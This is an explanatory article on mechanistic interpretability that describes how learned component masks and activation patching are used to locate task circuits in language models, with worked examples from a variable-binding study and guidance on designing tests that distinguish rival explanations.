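# Judging whether a learned component mask has found the circuit for a task

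## What a component mask is and what patching can show

A component mask is a list of 0s and 1s, one for each building block of a language model. The 1s mark the few blocks that researchers believe carry out a particular task. Masks are used in mechanistic interpretability, which examines and alters the internal activity of trained neural networks to learn how they compute their outputs. Researchers learn a mask by optimisation and then test it by patching. They copy the activity of the marked blocks from a run on one prompt into a run on another, and check whether the answer changes, or stays the same, as they predicted. If the prediction holds, they often report that they have found the "circuit" for the task, which may be true but is a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

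### Components and the running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each word of the prompt (strictly, each token, which may be a piece of a word) into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers. Every layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. These parts do not overwrite what came before. Each one reads the current vector and adds an output vector of its own. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out as a sum, which for the end of the network comes to:

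final stream = starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs

The model converts this total into one score per word of its vocabulary. The scores are called logits, and the word with the highest logit is the model's top answer. (A rescaling step, layer normalisation, makes the addition slightly inexact.)

From here on, a component is one attention head or one whole MLP layer, and its activation is the vector it adds to the residual stream. A circuit is the set of components, or of connections between components, claimed to carry out a task. A component mask lists components but not the connections between them, so it can describe a circuit only in the first, coarser sense.

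Researchers usually measure a component's effect on an answer by the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of a rival answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to probabilities because components add to the residual stream, so each adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference. The same change in logit difference can move a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

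### Patching, with numbers

Activation patching needs two prompts. The researcher replaces activations in a run on the base prompt with activations from a run on the source prompt. (Papers also call the base prompt "destination", "target" or "original".) Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in" as the base and "The Louvre is in" as the source. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the procedure as three runs: one on each prompt without changes, and one on the base prompt with a chosen activation replaced by the corresponding activation from the source run.

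This example uses an invented model with two components, neither of which reads the other's output. The starting vector gives 6 points to the word "the" and 1 each to "Rome" and "Paris". Head A adds points to the city that goes with the landmark, 4 to "Rome" on the Colosseum prompt and 5 to "Paris" on the Louvre prompt. MLP B raises city names in general, adding 2 points to each city on the Colosseum prompt and 3 to each on the Louvre prompt.

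| Run | Rome | Paris | the | Rome minus Paris | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt, untouched | 7 | 3 | 6 | +4 | Rome |
| Source prompt, untouched | 4 | 9 | 6 | −5 | Paris |
| Base prompt, A copied from source | 3 | 8 | 6 | −5 | Paris |
| Base prompt, B copied from source | 8 | 4 | 6 | +4 | Rome |
| Base prompt, B set to zero | 5 | 1 | 6 | +4 | the |

Patching A changes the answer to the source prompt's answer and exactly reproduces the source prompt's logit difference. Patching B changes B's activation but not the answer.

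The last row is an ablation, which replaces a component's activation with zero, with an average over many prompts, or with its value on another prompt, to remove the information it carries. Without B the model answers "the", so B matters for naming a city. The patch missed this because both prompts call for a city and B does the same job on each, while patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these will find components that process the person, but not those that determine that the answer is a country. Similarly, in an experiment in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the two prompts of each pair shared a variable name, so patching missed the part of the circuit that copies the name.

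### Why learn a mask at all

In the invented model, a researcher could just patch each component in turn and record which ones change the answer. In real models, components often work in combination, and patching them one at a time is then misleading.

Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy cases to show that a patching sweep can miss components, depending on the direction of copying. If an output appears only when both A and B carry the right signal, copying A alone into a run that lacks the signal doesn't produce the output, because B still lacks it. If either A or B is enough, removing the signal from A alone doesn't remove the output, because B still supplies it.

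Both problems turn up in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on a much-studied task. The prompt mentions two people, Mary and John, then names John again as the one handing over a drink, and breaks off just before the recipient's name. The right next word is "Mary". Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, paired such prompts with versions in which no name repeats, and patched the model's 144 heads in both directions. One of the heads that copy the right name into the answer (Name Mover heads) looked very important when they copied its activation from the normal prompt into the altered run, with an effect of 2.58 on the logit difference. Copying the other way gave 0.29. Another head, a backup, had an effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 once they had ablated the Name Movers. For any two components the arithmetic is:

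joint effect = effect of A alone + effect of B alone + interaction

With more components there is a further interaction term for every pair, every triple and so on, and no single-component score contains them.

The interactions are not always large. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, forced the output of a Name Mover head to a replacement value and tested whether the effect on the answer changed when they altered an earlier head that feeds it. In the median run, the effect shifted by 2.6% of its typical size. This offers limited reassurance, because forcing the Name Mover's output prevents it from changing in response to the earlier head, which is the route by which the earlier head is supposed to affect the answer. The comparison also needs runs that change or hold both heads at once, which patching one head at a time generally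 does not provide.

Researchers want to test sets of components, but there are far too many sets to test them all. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) searched 1,640 attention heads and MLP layers for those that retrieve a variable's value, and selected ten. These 1,640 components have 2¹⁶⁴⁰ subsets, or about 10⁴⁹⁴. About 3.8 × 10²⁵ of those subsets contain exactly ten components, and testing just these at a million per second would take more than a trillion years.

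Learning a mask avoids the need to test the possibilities one by one. The researcher gives every component an adjustable number between 0 and 1 and patches all components at once in proportion to their numbers. Gradient descent (repeated small corrections in whatever direction reduces the error) then adjusts the numbers towards a setting that produces the predicted answers with few components selected. Rounding each number to 0 or 1 gives the mask. Here 1 means "selected for patching"; some papers use the reverse. Davies and colleagues explain on their project page that they learn a mask because brute-force patching is slow and often misses components that work together. However, Barez and colleagues note that the results of optimisation methods in general can depend on chance and on settings such as the learning rate.

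### Two experiments called faithfulness

Once researchers have a selected set of components, they ask whether it is faithful, meaning roughly that it reproduces the full model's behavior on the task. They use "faithful" to describe the results of two quite different experiments.

Researchers can test a selected set of components in two ways. They can patch the set into an otherwise intact run by running the base prompt, overwriting the selected components with their activations from the source prompt, and letting every other component compute as usual. Or they can keep only the selected set by running the prompt of interest and ablating every other component (the complement). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this keep-only design. It replaces the complement with average activations and scales the result so that 1 matches the whole model and 0 matches a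 model with everything ablated.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compare patching the selected set with ablating its complement. A patched signal can travel onward through connections outside the circuit, whereas ablating the complement means the signal from the prompt can reach the output only through the circuit. Of the seven earlier studies they tabulated, three patched the circuit and four ablated the complement.

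A set of components can pass an experiment that patches in its activations but fail one that keeps only that set and ablates the rest. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later MLP neuron detects the combination and makes "Prize" more likely. If the model runs on two random words, patching in just the neuron's activation from the "Nobel Peace" run restores "Prize", because that activation already reflects the early head's work. If the model runs on "Nobel Peace" with everything except the neuron ablated, the neuron no longer receives "Nobel" and the model loses the answer. In their terms, patching in the right activations needs only a cross-section of the circuit, whereas the keep-only experiment needs all of it.

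Interchangeable components produce the opposite mismatch. If either of two heads is enough to deliver the answer, keeping only one of them preserves the answer. But patching that head into an intact run may change nothing, because the other head still delivers the old answer.

### What a successful test licenses

When either experiment produces the predicted answers, one might make three different claims about how the unpatched model does the task. Each claim needs stronger evidence than the one before it.

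The weakest claim is that the components can control the answer. A successful patch shows this directly for the prompts tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. An intervention supports the claim that changing an activation changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the activation is *the* refusal mechanism. Control is also easy to achieve. In the invented model, patching A and B together recreates the source run, so a mask that selects every component controls the answer perfectly without helping to locate the circuit.

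A stronger claim is that the components carry a specific piece of information. Head A might carry "the landmark is the Louvre" or the finished answer "Paris", and the patch in the table gives the same result in both cases. A different source prompt could distinguish these cases. Suppose the source asks for the Louvre's country and the base asks for the Colosseum's city. Patching the head should produce "Paris" if it carries the landmark and "France" if it carries the finished answer.

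Much of a patch's effect may also have nothing to do with the information the component is said to carry. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions along with a sentence in which an expert endorses a wrong option, and tested whether this cue still influences a model's processing when it later explains its choice. In the strongest case, editing activations along a direction fitted to the cue had a clear effect, but a direction fitted the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of it. That experiment edited directions within activations rather than swapping whole components, but a component patch needs the same kind of comparison before anyone says what information the component carries.

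The strongest claim about a component mask is that it selects the parts the model normally uses. Getting the right answer from an intervention doesn't establish this, because the intervention can produce that answer by an abnormal route. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives a small numerical example. An activation has three coordinates, and the output is the sum of the last two. One input gives (2, 0, 1) and another gives (0, 0, 0), so the normal outputs are 1 and 0, and the difference comes entirely from the third coordinate. If we copy into the second activation only the part of the difference that lies along the direction midway between the first two coordinates, it becomes (1, 1, 0). The output is then 1, matching the first input's, but it comes from the second coordinate, which is normally zero for both inputs.

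Component masks avoid this problem because they copy a component's whole activation, which *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out leaves the dormant part unchanged. Even with partial patches, how often such detours occur seems to vary a good deal. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) examined learned partial patches that could not use the leading directions of the activation. None of 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B showed the paper's warning sign of a detour, compared with 30 to 32 percent of successes in Qwen2.5-7B on matching verbs to their subjects. The flagged cases drove active neurons beyond their usual range, which is grounds for suspicion but does not prove that a detour occurred.

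Redundancy is a particular problem for whole-component masks. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components replaced about 70 percent of the effect of a disabled part. The keep-only experiment disables nearly everything, including any main component the mask has missed. Backups in the selected set may then take over and preserve the answer, even if they contribute very little when the model runs undisturbed.

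## From test pairs to a learned mask: the variable-binding study

Davies and colleagues selected their ten components with a procedure they call Desiderata-based Component Masking. A desideratum is a property the components should have, expressed as a set of test pairs. The researcher supplies one or more desiderata and uses gradient descent to search for a small mask that satisfies them. The 2023 study was a short workshop paper on one model and one task, but other groups still use its method or close variants, and it illustrates most of the decisions that go into a component mask.

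### Turning a hypothesis into triples

The study concerns prompts such as "x = 31, y = 12, x + y =". To complete one, a model needs the value that the prompt assigned to x. Linking a variable to its value is called variable binding. Davies and colleagues guessed that certain components of LLaMA-13B, a 40-layer language model that Meta released in 2023, copy the value of x to the last token of the prompt, where it is combined with y. They wanted to find the components that do the copying, not the ones that do the arithmetic.

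Each test consists of a base prompt, a source prompt and a target answer. The target is what the model should output on the base prompt when the right components' activations are replaced with those from the source prompt. It can be the source prompt's answer, the base prompt's answer, or a third answer that neither prompt would normally produce. Davies and colleagues wrote two desiderata, Value Dependence and Operation Invariance. The numbers below are invented but follow their format.

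| Desideratum | Base prompt | Source prompt | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Dependence | x = 31, y = 12, x + y = (43) | x = 52, y = 12, x + y = (64) | 64 |
| Operation Invariance | x = 31, y = 12, x + y = (43) | x = 31, y = 12, x − y = (19) | 43 |

Value Dependence is an output-changing test. If the selected components carry the value of x, patching them replaces 31 with 52, and the rest of the model adds 12 to get 64. But components that carry the finished answer also pass, because patching them inserts 64 directly.

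Operation Invariance is an output-preserving test. Components that carry x hold 31 on both prompts, so the model still answers 43 when they are patched. Patching components that carry the finished answer brings in 19 instead.

### The mask, the patch and the loss

During training, each component's output is a blend set by its mask value m:

activation used = (1 − m) × component's own activation + m × stored activation from the source prompt

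Davies and colleagues write the formula with a weight w = 1 − m instead of m, so in their paper a weight of 0 marks a selected component.

The component's "own activation" is the one it computes during the patched run, not the one it had in the untouched base run. A head in layer 18, for example, reads a residual stream that already contains whatever the patch inserted in earlier layers. Unselected components therefore respond to the patches below them, which lets a copied value of x reach the arithmetic. A fully selected component does not respond, because its stored activation overwrites whatever it computes. So the benefit of patching one component depends on which others the mask currently patches, and the gradient reflects this at every step.

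The quantity to minimise is:

total loss = sum over desiderata of (average loss over that desideratum's triples) + λ × sparsity penalty

For both desiderata, Davies and colleagues compute the loss on a single triple by subtracting the logit of the target answer from the logit of the other prompt's answer. They score only the first digit, so in the example above the Value Dependence loss is the logit of "4" minus the logit of "6", and the Operation Invariance loss is the logit of "1" minus the logit of "4".

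Without the penalty, the optimiser could freely patch components that contribute almost nothing. The study uses an ℓ0.5 penalty, which in its simplest form is the sum of the square roots of the mask values. Two components at 0.5 give a penalty of 1.41, while one component at 1 gives a penalty of 1, so the penalty is lower when the patching is concentrated in a few components than when it is spread thinly. The strength λ sets how much the loss must improve to justify a larger mask.

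After each update, the procedure resets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. At the end of training, it rounds every value to 0 or 1. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

### The LLaMA-13B experiment

The 1,640 components are LLaMA-13B's 1,600 attention heads and 40 MLP layers. Davies and colleagues patched each of them only at the final token, where they expected the copied value to arrive. This keeps the search small but rules out any component that acts earlier in the prompt. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) found such components on a related task in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, which studied how the smaller Llama-7B keeps track of which object is in which box. Of the 90 heads in their initial circuit, 30 acted at tokens before the last one. A mask confined to the final token could find at most the last stage of such a process.

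The dataset had 90 training and 90 test examples, each with two-digit values for x and y and either addition or subtraction. The first digit of the expected answer was spread evenly over 1 to 9, so that a mask could not score well by always producing the same digit. Training used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 0.03, and alternated between steps on the two desiderata to save memory.

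These are the complete results. Change accuracy is the share of Value Dependence tests on which the model gives the source prompt's answer. Preserve accuracy is the share of Operation Invariance tests on which the model keeps the base prompt's answer.

| Mask | Change, + and − | Preserve, + and − | Change, × | Preserve, + and × | Components patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18% | 91% | 11% | 93% | 0 |
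| Trained on Value Dependence only | 93% | 11% | 82% | 13% | 10 |
| Trained on both | 84% | 82% | 84% | 91% | 10 |

The first row gives the baselines. With nothing patched, the model's answer still counts as changed on 18 percent of the tests, presumably because the two prompts' answers sometimes share a first digit or because the model makes a mistake. If the nine possible first digits were equally likely, two answers would share one by chance about 11 percent of the time. LLaMA-13B gets the first digit right 91 percent of the time without patching, so a preserve accuracy of 82 percent is a loss of nine points from that baseline, rather than eighteen from a perfect score.

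The mask trained on Value Dependence alone has the highest change accuracy in the table, 93 percent, but its preserve accuracy is only 11 percent. When the source prompt has a minus sign in place of a plus, patching the mask's ten components usually makes the model's correct answer wrong. Training on both desiderata lowers change accuracy by nine points and raises preserve accuracy to 82 percent. The two masks clearly behave differently, but how to combine the two accuracies into a verdict is a separate question.

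The two masks also have only one component in common, MLP 27. The mask trained on one desideratum contains ten MLP layers (18, 27 to 33, 35 and 36) and no heads. The mask trained on both contains nine heads in layers 11 to 19 and one MLP, in layer 27. Davies and colleagues suggest that the late MLPs write the computed result into the residual stream, and that adding Operation Invariance steers the search towards the heads that copy the value of x. This fits the reasoning above about the two kinds of component, but it doesn't account for MLP 27, which is well above the nine heads. Davies and colleagues don't discuss it.

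The penalty may also have favoured the MLPs. It is the same for one head as for one whole MLP layer, although each layer of this model has forty heads and only one MLP. If both routes to the target are open, as they are under Value Dependence, the optimiser gets more effect per unit of penalty from MLPs. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, found a related imbalance when they put heads and individual MLP neurons into one pool. Their search selected almost only neurons, so they had to group the neurons of each layer into a single unit, as Davies and colleagues had done.

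### Transfer to multiplication

Neither mask was trained on multiplication. Davies and colleagues tested both masks on Value Dependence problems that used only multiplication, and on Operation Invariance problems that swapped addition for multiplication or the reverse. The mask trained on both desiderata scored 84 and 91 percent, respectively. Davies and colleagues found this surprising and took it as a sign that the ten components copy variable values before the model operates on them.

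The 84 percent is weak evidence for that, since the late MLPs scored 82 percent on the same problems. Components that carry a finished answer can carry a product as well as a sum. The preserve accuracy is more informative. Patching the nine heads and MLP 27 from a multiplication prompt into an addition prompt left the answer unchanged on 91 percent of tests, compared with 13 percent for the late MLPs. We would expect this if the nine heads and MLP 27 carry an operand regardless of the operation.

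The rise in preserve accuracy from 82 percent on the trained operations to 91 percent on the new ones could be sampling noise. With 90 test examples, a score in the low eighties has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and more if the 90 were divided between the two desiderata. The paper gives no score for ten randomly chosen components, and it has no experiment that keeps only these ten and ablates the rest. The results therefore show that these components can control the answer, and a good deal about what information provides that control, but not whether the model normally relies on them.

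### What the researcher still has to decide

**Penalty strength.** λ determines how many components the mask selects, and no formula gives the right value, so Davies and colleagues trained masks at several strengths. When too few components were patched, change accuracy was low, which they took to mean that some of the copying heads were missing. About ten components was the smallest number that scored well on both tests, so they used that setting for their main results. Masks trained on Value Dependence alone did not do well on both tests at any size, so their failure in the table is not due to the choice of ten components.

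They judged the series on held-out problems, but the study describes only a training set and a test set. If they used the same problems to choose λ and to measure the reported 84 and 82 percent, those figures are somewhat too high. The effect is probably small with so few masks to choose from, and a third set of examples would have removed it. The study also reports the accuracies of the masks in the series but not which components each one includes, so we can't tell whether the larger masks contain the smaller ones. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, ten masks trained at different strengths were almost perfectly nested, though for a different kind of unit.

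A logit difference has no upper limit, so the optimiser can keep reducing the loss on tests that the mask already passes. Suppose one mask puts the target ahead by 1 on each of two tests, and another puts it ahead by 6 on one test and behind by 1 on the other. The average lead is 1 for the first mask and 2.5 for the second, so the second has the lower loss even though it fails half the tests. Summing the loss over desiderata creates the same problem, because large margins on one desideratum can offset failures on the other.

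It also makes λ hard to carry over between studies. Yan and colleagues point out that metrics differ in scale, and that even a single metric can change scale during training, so a penalty that suits one setting may be far too weak or too strong in another. They minimise 1/(1 + metric) instead, which levels off as the metric grows. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) includes a loss term that drops to zero once the right answer leads by a set margin. The Gemma work trains the mask to match the full model's logit difference, so overshooting counts as an error.

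**Blended activations in training, whole ones at test.** The invented two-component model from the previous section shows what can go wrong. There, head A adds 4 points to "Rome" on the base prompt and 5 to "Paris" on the source prompt, and the two cities are otherwise level. With a mask value of m on head A:

Rome minus Paris = 4 × (1 − m) − 5 × m = 4 − 9m

At m = 0.45 the difference is −0.05, so as far as the loss is concerned the patch has already moved the answer to Paris. Rounding turns 0.45 into 0, and the answer is Rome again by 4 points. (At m = 0.45 the model's top word is in fact "the", with 6 points against about 5.2 for each city. A loss that compares two cities cannot register this.)

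Davies and colleagues found that rounding typically made little difference, and credit the sparsity penalty. Yan and colleagues are less satisfied with that penalty. It makes small values expensive relative to their effect, but it doesn't specifically punish a value for being halfway: a lone component at 0.5 costs 0.71, less than it would at 1. Their own penalty for each component is:

λ₁ × m + λ₂ × m × (1 − m)

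The second term is zero at mask values of 0 and 1 and largest at 0.5. A component at 0.5 has a larger penalty than a fully patched one whenever λ₂ is more than twice λ₁. Every mask value starts at 0.5, λ₁ and λ₂ increase gradually, and training stops when few enough values remain above 0.5.

Yan and colleagues also tried the 2023 method as a baseline and report that it "consistently failed in practice", which they attribute to its loss and penalty. This failure is hard to reconcile with the table above and suggests at least that the method is sensitive to its settings. On the variable-binding data, their own search selected eight heads and two MLPs from LLaMA-13B, and five of those heads are also in the 2023 mask.

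Each row of the results table describes a single mask, and the series over λ has one training run per point, so we can't tell how much of a mask is determined by the task and how much by the particular run. Prakash and colleagues repeated their evaluation ten times, but they used the same selected heads on fresh test prompts, which measures variation across prompts rather than across training runs.

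### How later masks differ

Most later versions replace clamping and rounding with a method that makes training more like the test. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, use a hard choice throughout. They add a vector representing a concept to a model's activations at one of ten token positions, or add nothing, and ask the model which position they altered. They then use a mask to select middle-layer attention heads whose outputs, when patched at the final token, make the model report or deny an alteration.

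Each head has a learned weight, which a sigmoid function converts into a soft score:

soft score = sigmoid(weight ÷ temperature)

The temperature falls from 1.0 to 0.1 over training, which pushes the scores towards 0 and 1. A weight of 1, for example, gives a score of 0.73 at the start and above 0.999 at the end. Every forward run fully patches the 32 heads with the highest scores and leaves the others unpatched, while the backward calculation computes corrections as if the soft scores had been used. With this method, called a straight-through estimator, training uses whole patches, as testing does, instead of blends. The corrections are only approximate, because they are computed for a smoother function than the one the model ran.

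The loss in the variable-binding study also levels off as the margin grows. It is the negative logarithm of the sigmoid of the margin by which the model favours the wanted kind of response. Of the two masks compared earlier, it correctly gives the lower loss to the one that passes both tests. That mask passes each test by 1 point and has an average loss of 0.31, while the mask that wins one test by 6 and loses the other by 1 has an average loss of 0.66.

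Fixing the number of heads in advance removes the need to choose λ, but researchers must still decide how many heads to select. Zou and colleagues tried sizes from 1 to 64 on validation data and compared each learned mask with randomly drawn heads from the same layers. Before using the test data, they chose 32, the smallest size at which the learned masks beat random ones in both directions in all three models. In Qwen3-4B, restoring the selected heads to their unaltered state raised the share of "none" answers on altered runs from 37.7 to 81.5 percent. The masks are less sparse than they sound, because 32 heads are only 3 to 4 percent of each model's heads but between a seventh and a quarter of those the search could choose from.

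Other methods add random noise. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, draw each mask value from a Gumbel-sigmoid distribution by adding noise to the learned weight, applying a sigmoid and thresholding the result at 0.5. A component with a weight near zero then moves in and out of the mask between training steps, and only a strongly positive or negative weight gives a stable result. Haider and colleagues use a related distribution that stretches the noisy score slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then clips it to that range, so some mask values are exactly 0 or 1 during training.

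Yu and colleagues also changed what the mask covers. Their mask selects individual weights inside components and the connections between components, and sets everything else to zero. This keep-only design differs from that of Davies and colleagues, who patched into an intact run. Yu and colleagues' loss has one term that favors masks whose selected part reproduces the model's answers, and another that favors masks whose remainder cannot. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies the same scheme to models that process sound. Haider and colleagues mask units of several sizes at once, from whole attention and MLP blocks down to single neurons, and switching off a block switches off everything inside it. In their notation, a 1 keeps the normal activation and a 0 replaces it.

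A mask can also select part of what a head does. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, studied how Llama-70B picks an item of a given type, such as a fruit, out of a list. They patched only each head's query, the vector that determines which earlier tokens the head attends to. If the source prompt asks for a fruit and the base prompt asks for a vehicle from a different list, the target answer is the fruit in the base prompt's list, which neither prompt would normally produce. Patching one head at a time often had too little effect because other heads counteracted it, so the researchers learned a mask from 1,024 examples. Patching the queries of the selected heads produced the target on 86 percent of object-category tests.

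Some masks are finer still and select directions within an activation. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) keeps the 2023 method of clamping and rounding but applies it to singular vectors, the main directions along which a set of stored activations varies, with 80 training and 80 validation examples. The Gemma work masks the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few parts that are easier to interpret. One of its circuits recovered 95 percent of the full model's performance with fewer than twenty features. Researchers can learn more about what information matters from such masks than from a list of heads. But these masks patch only part of an activation, which brings back the risk of detours.

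## Choosing tests that separate rival explanations

A patching result counts against an explanation only if that explanation predicted a different result. For example, the Value Dependence test could not count against the late MLPs because components that carry the finished answer also pass it, so more tests of the same kind would not have helped. It is better to list the rival explanations before writing the prompts, work out what each one predicts, and choose prompt pairs on which the predictions differ.

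### Four rivals and three tests

Suppose a mask has selected some components on prompts like those Davies and colleagues used. These components might carry the value of x, the finished answer, the operation (add or subtract), or nothing that affects the answer. The base prompt in every column of this table is "x = 5, y = 2, x + y =", which the model normally answers with 7. Each cell gives the predicted answer after patching.

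| The set carries | Source: x = 8, y = 2, x + y (10) | Source: x = 5, y = 2, x − y (3) | Source: x = 8, y = 2, x − y (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the value of x | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| the finished answer | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| the operation | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| nothing relevant | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The first source prompt gives a simple output-changing test, and the second gives an output-preserving test. The third changes both x and the operation. If the set carries the value of x, patching replaces 5 with 8 and the rest of the model still adds 2, so the answer is 10. If the set carries the finished answer, patching changes the answer to 6. If it carries the operation, the model subtracts 2 from 5 and answers 3. If it has no effect, the answer stays 7. The target, 10, differs from both prompts' own answers. Neither desideratum in the 2023 study has a target of this kind.

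The two simpler tests can also show that a component carries the value of x, but only when used together. The output-changing test alone leaves open whether the component carries the value or the finished answer, and the output-preserving test alone leaves open whether it carries the value or nothing. Only a component that carries the value gives 10 on one test and 7 on the other.

This works well when a set behaves the same way on every prompt. But a set that acts as an answer carrier on half the prompts and does nothing on the other half scores 50 percent on both simple tests. So does a set that carries the value on half the prompts and the operation on the other half. The third-answer test distinguishes the two sets because the first produces a mixture of 6s and 7s and the second a mixture of 10s and 3s. For the same reason, it helps to count every answer the patched model gives, not only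 how often it gives the target answer.

Even the third-answer pair leaves some rivals together. Since y is 2 in both prompts, a set that carries both x and y also predicts 10, and a set that carries x and the operation predicts 6, just like an answer carrier. Changing the source to "x = 8, y = 3, x − y =" (5) fixes this:

| Carried from the source | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| nothing | 7 |
| x | 10 |
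| y | 8 |
| operation | 3 |
| x and y | 11 |
| x and operation | 6 |
| y and operation | 2 |
| all three, or the finished answer | 5 |

The scoring must distinguish the answers that rival explanations predict. The first-digit scoring used in the 2023 study would treat 10 and 11 as the same answer. Two explanations can also predict the same answer by coincidence. With "x = 9, y = 2, x − y =" as the source, the answer is 7, so an answer carrier and an inert set look identical. A short script can compute the predictions for every pair and discard the pairs on which two rivals agree.

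Producing the third answer is stronger evidence than failing to produce it, because a failure can have several explanations. If the patched model still outputs 7, the set may be inert, or it may carry x while other components keep supplying the old value. If the set contains both value-copying heads and a late component that writes the answer, the model may well output 6, because the late component's stored activation overwrites the heads' effect. For the 2023 mask, running third-answer pairs with and without MLP 27 would help to show whether it belongs with the nine heads.

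### When the output can't decide

Rival explanations can differ on how the model computes an answer, as well as where it stores the answer. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to compute a² − b² modulo 113. The model could square both numbers and subtract, or it could multiply (a + b) by (a − b). Both methods give the same output for every input, so task accuracy can't show which one the model uses.

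The two explanations do differ in their intermediate values. Lepori and colleagues learned masks over the neurons inside a block so that the block's outputs would cluster by the value of a proposed variable. They then tested whether a simple classifier could identify that value from the outputs on new data. For the attention block, accuracy was at the ceiling for a² and −b² and at the floor for a + b and a − b. The model had evidently learned to square and subtract, and a patching-based method gave the same result.

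Patching can also show whether a model computes a² − b² by subtracting the squares or by multiplying a + b by a − b, because the two methods predict different answers that match neither the base nor the source. Suppose the base has a = 5 and b = 2 (answer 21) and the source has a = 8 and b = 4 (answer 48). Patching a component that carries a² from the source into the base should give 64 − 4 = 60. Patching one that carries a + b should give 12 × 3 = 36.

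### Empty preserve tests

A test that checks whether the output stays the same is easy to pass for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. A set of components that has no effect on the output passes every such test, which is why the unpatched model outscored the learned mask on Operation Invariance.

Passing a patching test is equally uninformative if the patched components have the same activations on the source prompt as on the base prompt, because the patch then changes nothing. In the extreme case, every rival explanation predicts the same output. For example, if the base is "x = 2, y = 2, x + y =" and the source is "x = 2, y = 2, x × y =", both answers are 4. The predicted output after patching is therefore also 4, whether the patched components carry the variables' values, the answer or the operation, or have no effect on the output.

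A component that carries only the value of x should be the same on both prompts of an Operation Invariance pair, so it should pass. Passing is meaningful because a component that carries the answer would fail. But a head that carries y, or the fact that the prompt contains an equals sign, is also the same on both prompts and would pass too. A preserve test therefore needs to be paired with a second test on which the same set of components has a visible effect.

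Before using a test, a researcher can run it on two trivial masks.

Patching every component makes the model give the source prompt's answer, and the test should count that as a failure. If the test counts it as a pass, passing doesn't show that the mask has narrowed anything down.

If you patch nothing, the model gives the base prompt's answer, and the test should again count that as a failure. If the test counts it as a success, passing doesn't show that the mask does anything.

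A simple output-changing test fails the first check because its target is the source prompt's answer, and a simple output-preserving test fails the second because its target is the base prompt's answer. A third-answer test passes both if its target differs from those two answers. The simple tests are still useful because together they can rule out both trivial masks, so they should be reported together.

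### Object, label or position

Prakash and colleagues (2024) found a box-tracking circuit of 72 heads, in four groups, in Llama-7B, then used this kind of design to work out what each group passes on. When the model reads that the document is in Box X and must then complete "Box X contains the", the heads might carry the object itself, the label of the box, or the object's place in the list.

Their illustration uses three boxes, although the experiments used seven. In the base prompt, the document is in Box X, the pot is in Box Y and the cross is in Box Z, and the query is about Box X. In the source prompt, the book is in Box A, the cup is in Box B and the computer is in Box C. The last words of the source prompt vary with the test.

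| Test | Source prompt asks about | Target | Reason for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Box B | cup | the source prompt's answer |
| Label | Box Y | pot | what the base prompt puts in Box Y |
| Position | Box C | cross | third in the base list, as the computer is in the source |

The label and position tests each have a target that differs from both the source prompt's answer and the original prompt's answer. In the position test, patching everything gives "computer" and patching nothing gives "document", and both are wrong. The object test is weaker because its target is the source prompt's own answer, so patching everything passes. Its prompt pair can still separate object from position if the researcher counts both the target answer and "pot", because patching components that carry position would produce "pot".

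Prakash and colleagues trained one mask per test for each of the four groups, using 1,000 examples and selecting only from the heads in that group. They then patched the selected heads on ten fresh sets of 500 samples.

| Group | Heads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, which feeds the output directly | 40 | all 40 selected for the object |
| B | 7 | 5 selected for position (71%) |
| C | 20 | 14 selected for position (70%) |
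| D | 5 | no clear role in any of the three |

They concluded that the model finds the right object mainly by its position in the list, and that groups C and B detect the position and pass it on, while group A fetches the object there.

Some of these assignments are better supported than others. The mask for group A selected all 40 heads in its pool, so the result describes the group as a whole and may not hold for each head. Because the search was limited to these groups, the masks also could not find a position-carrying head that the earlier circuit search had missed.

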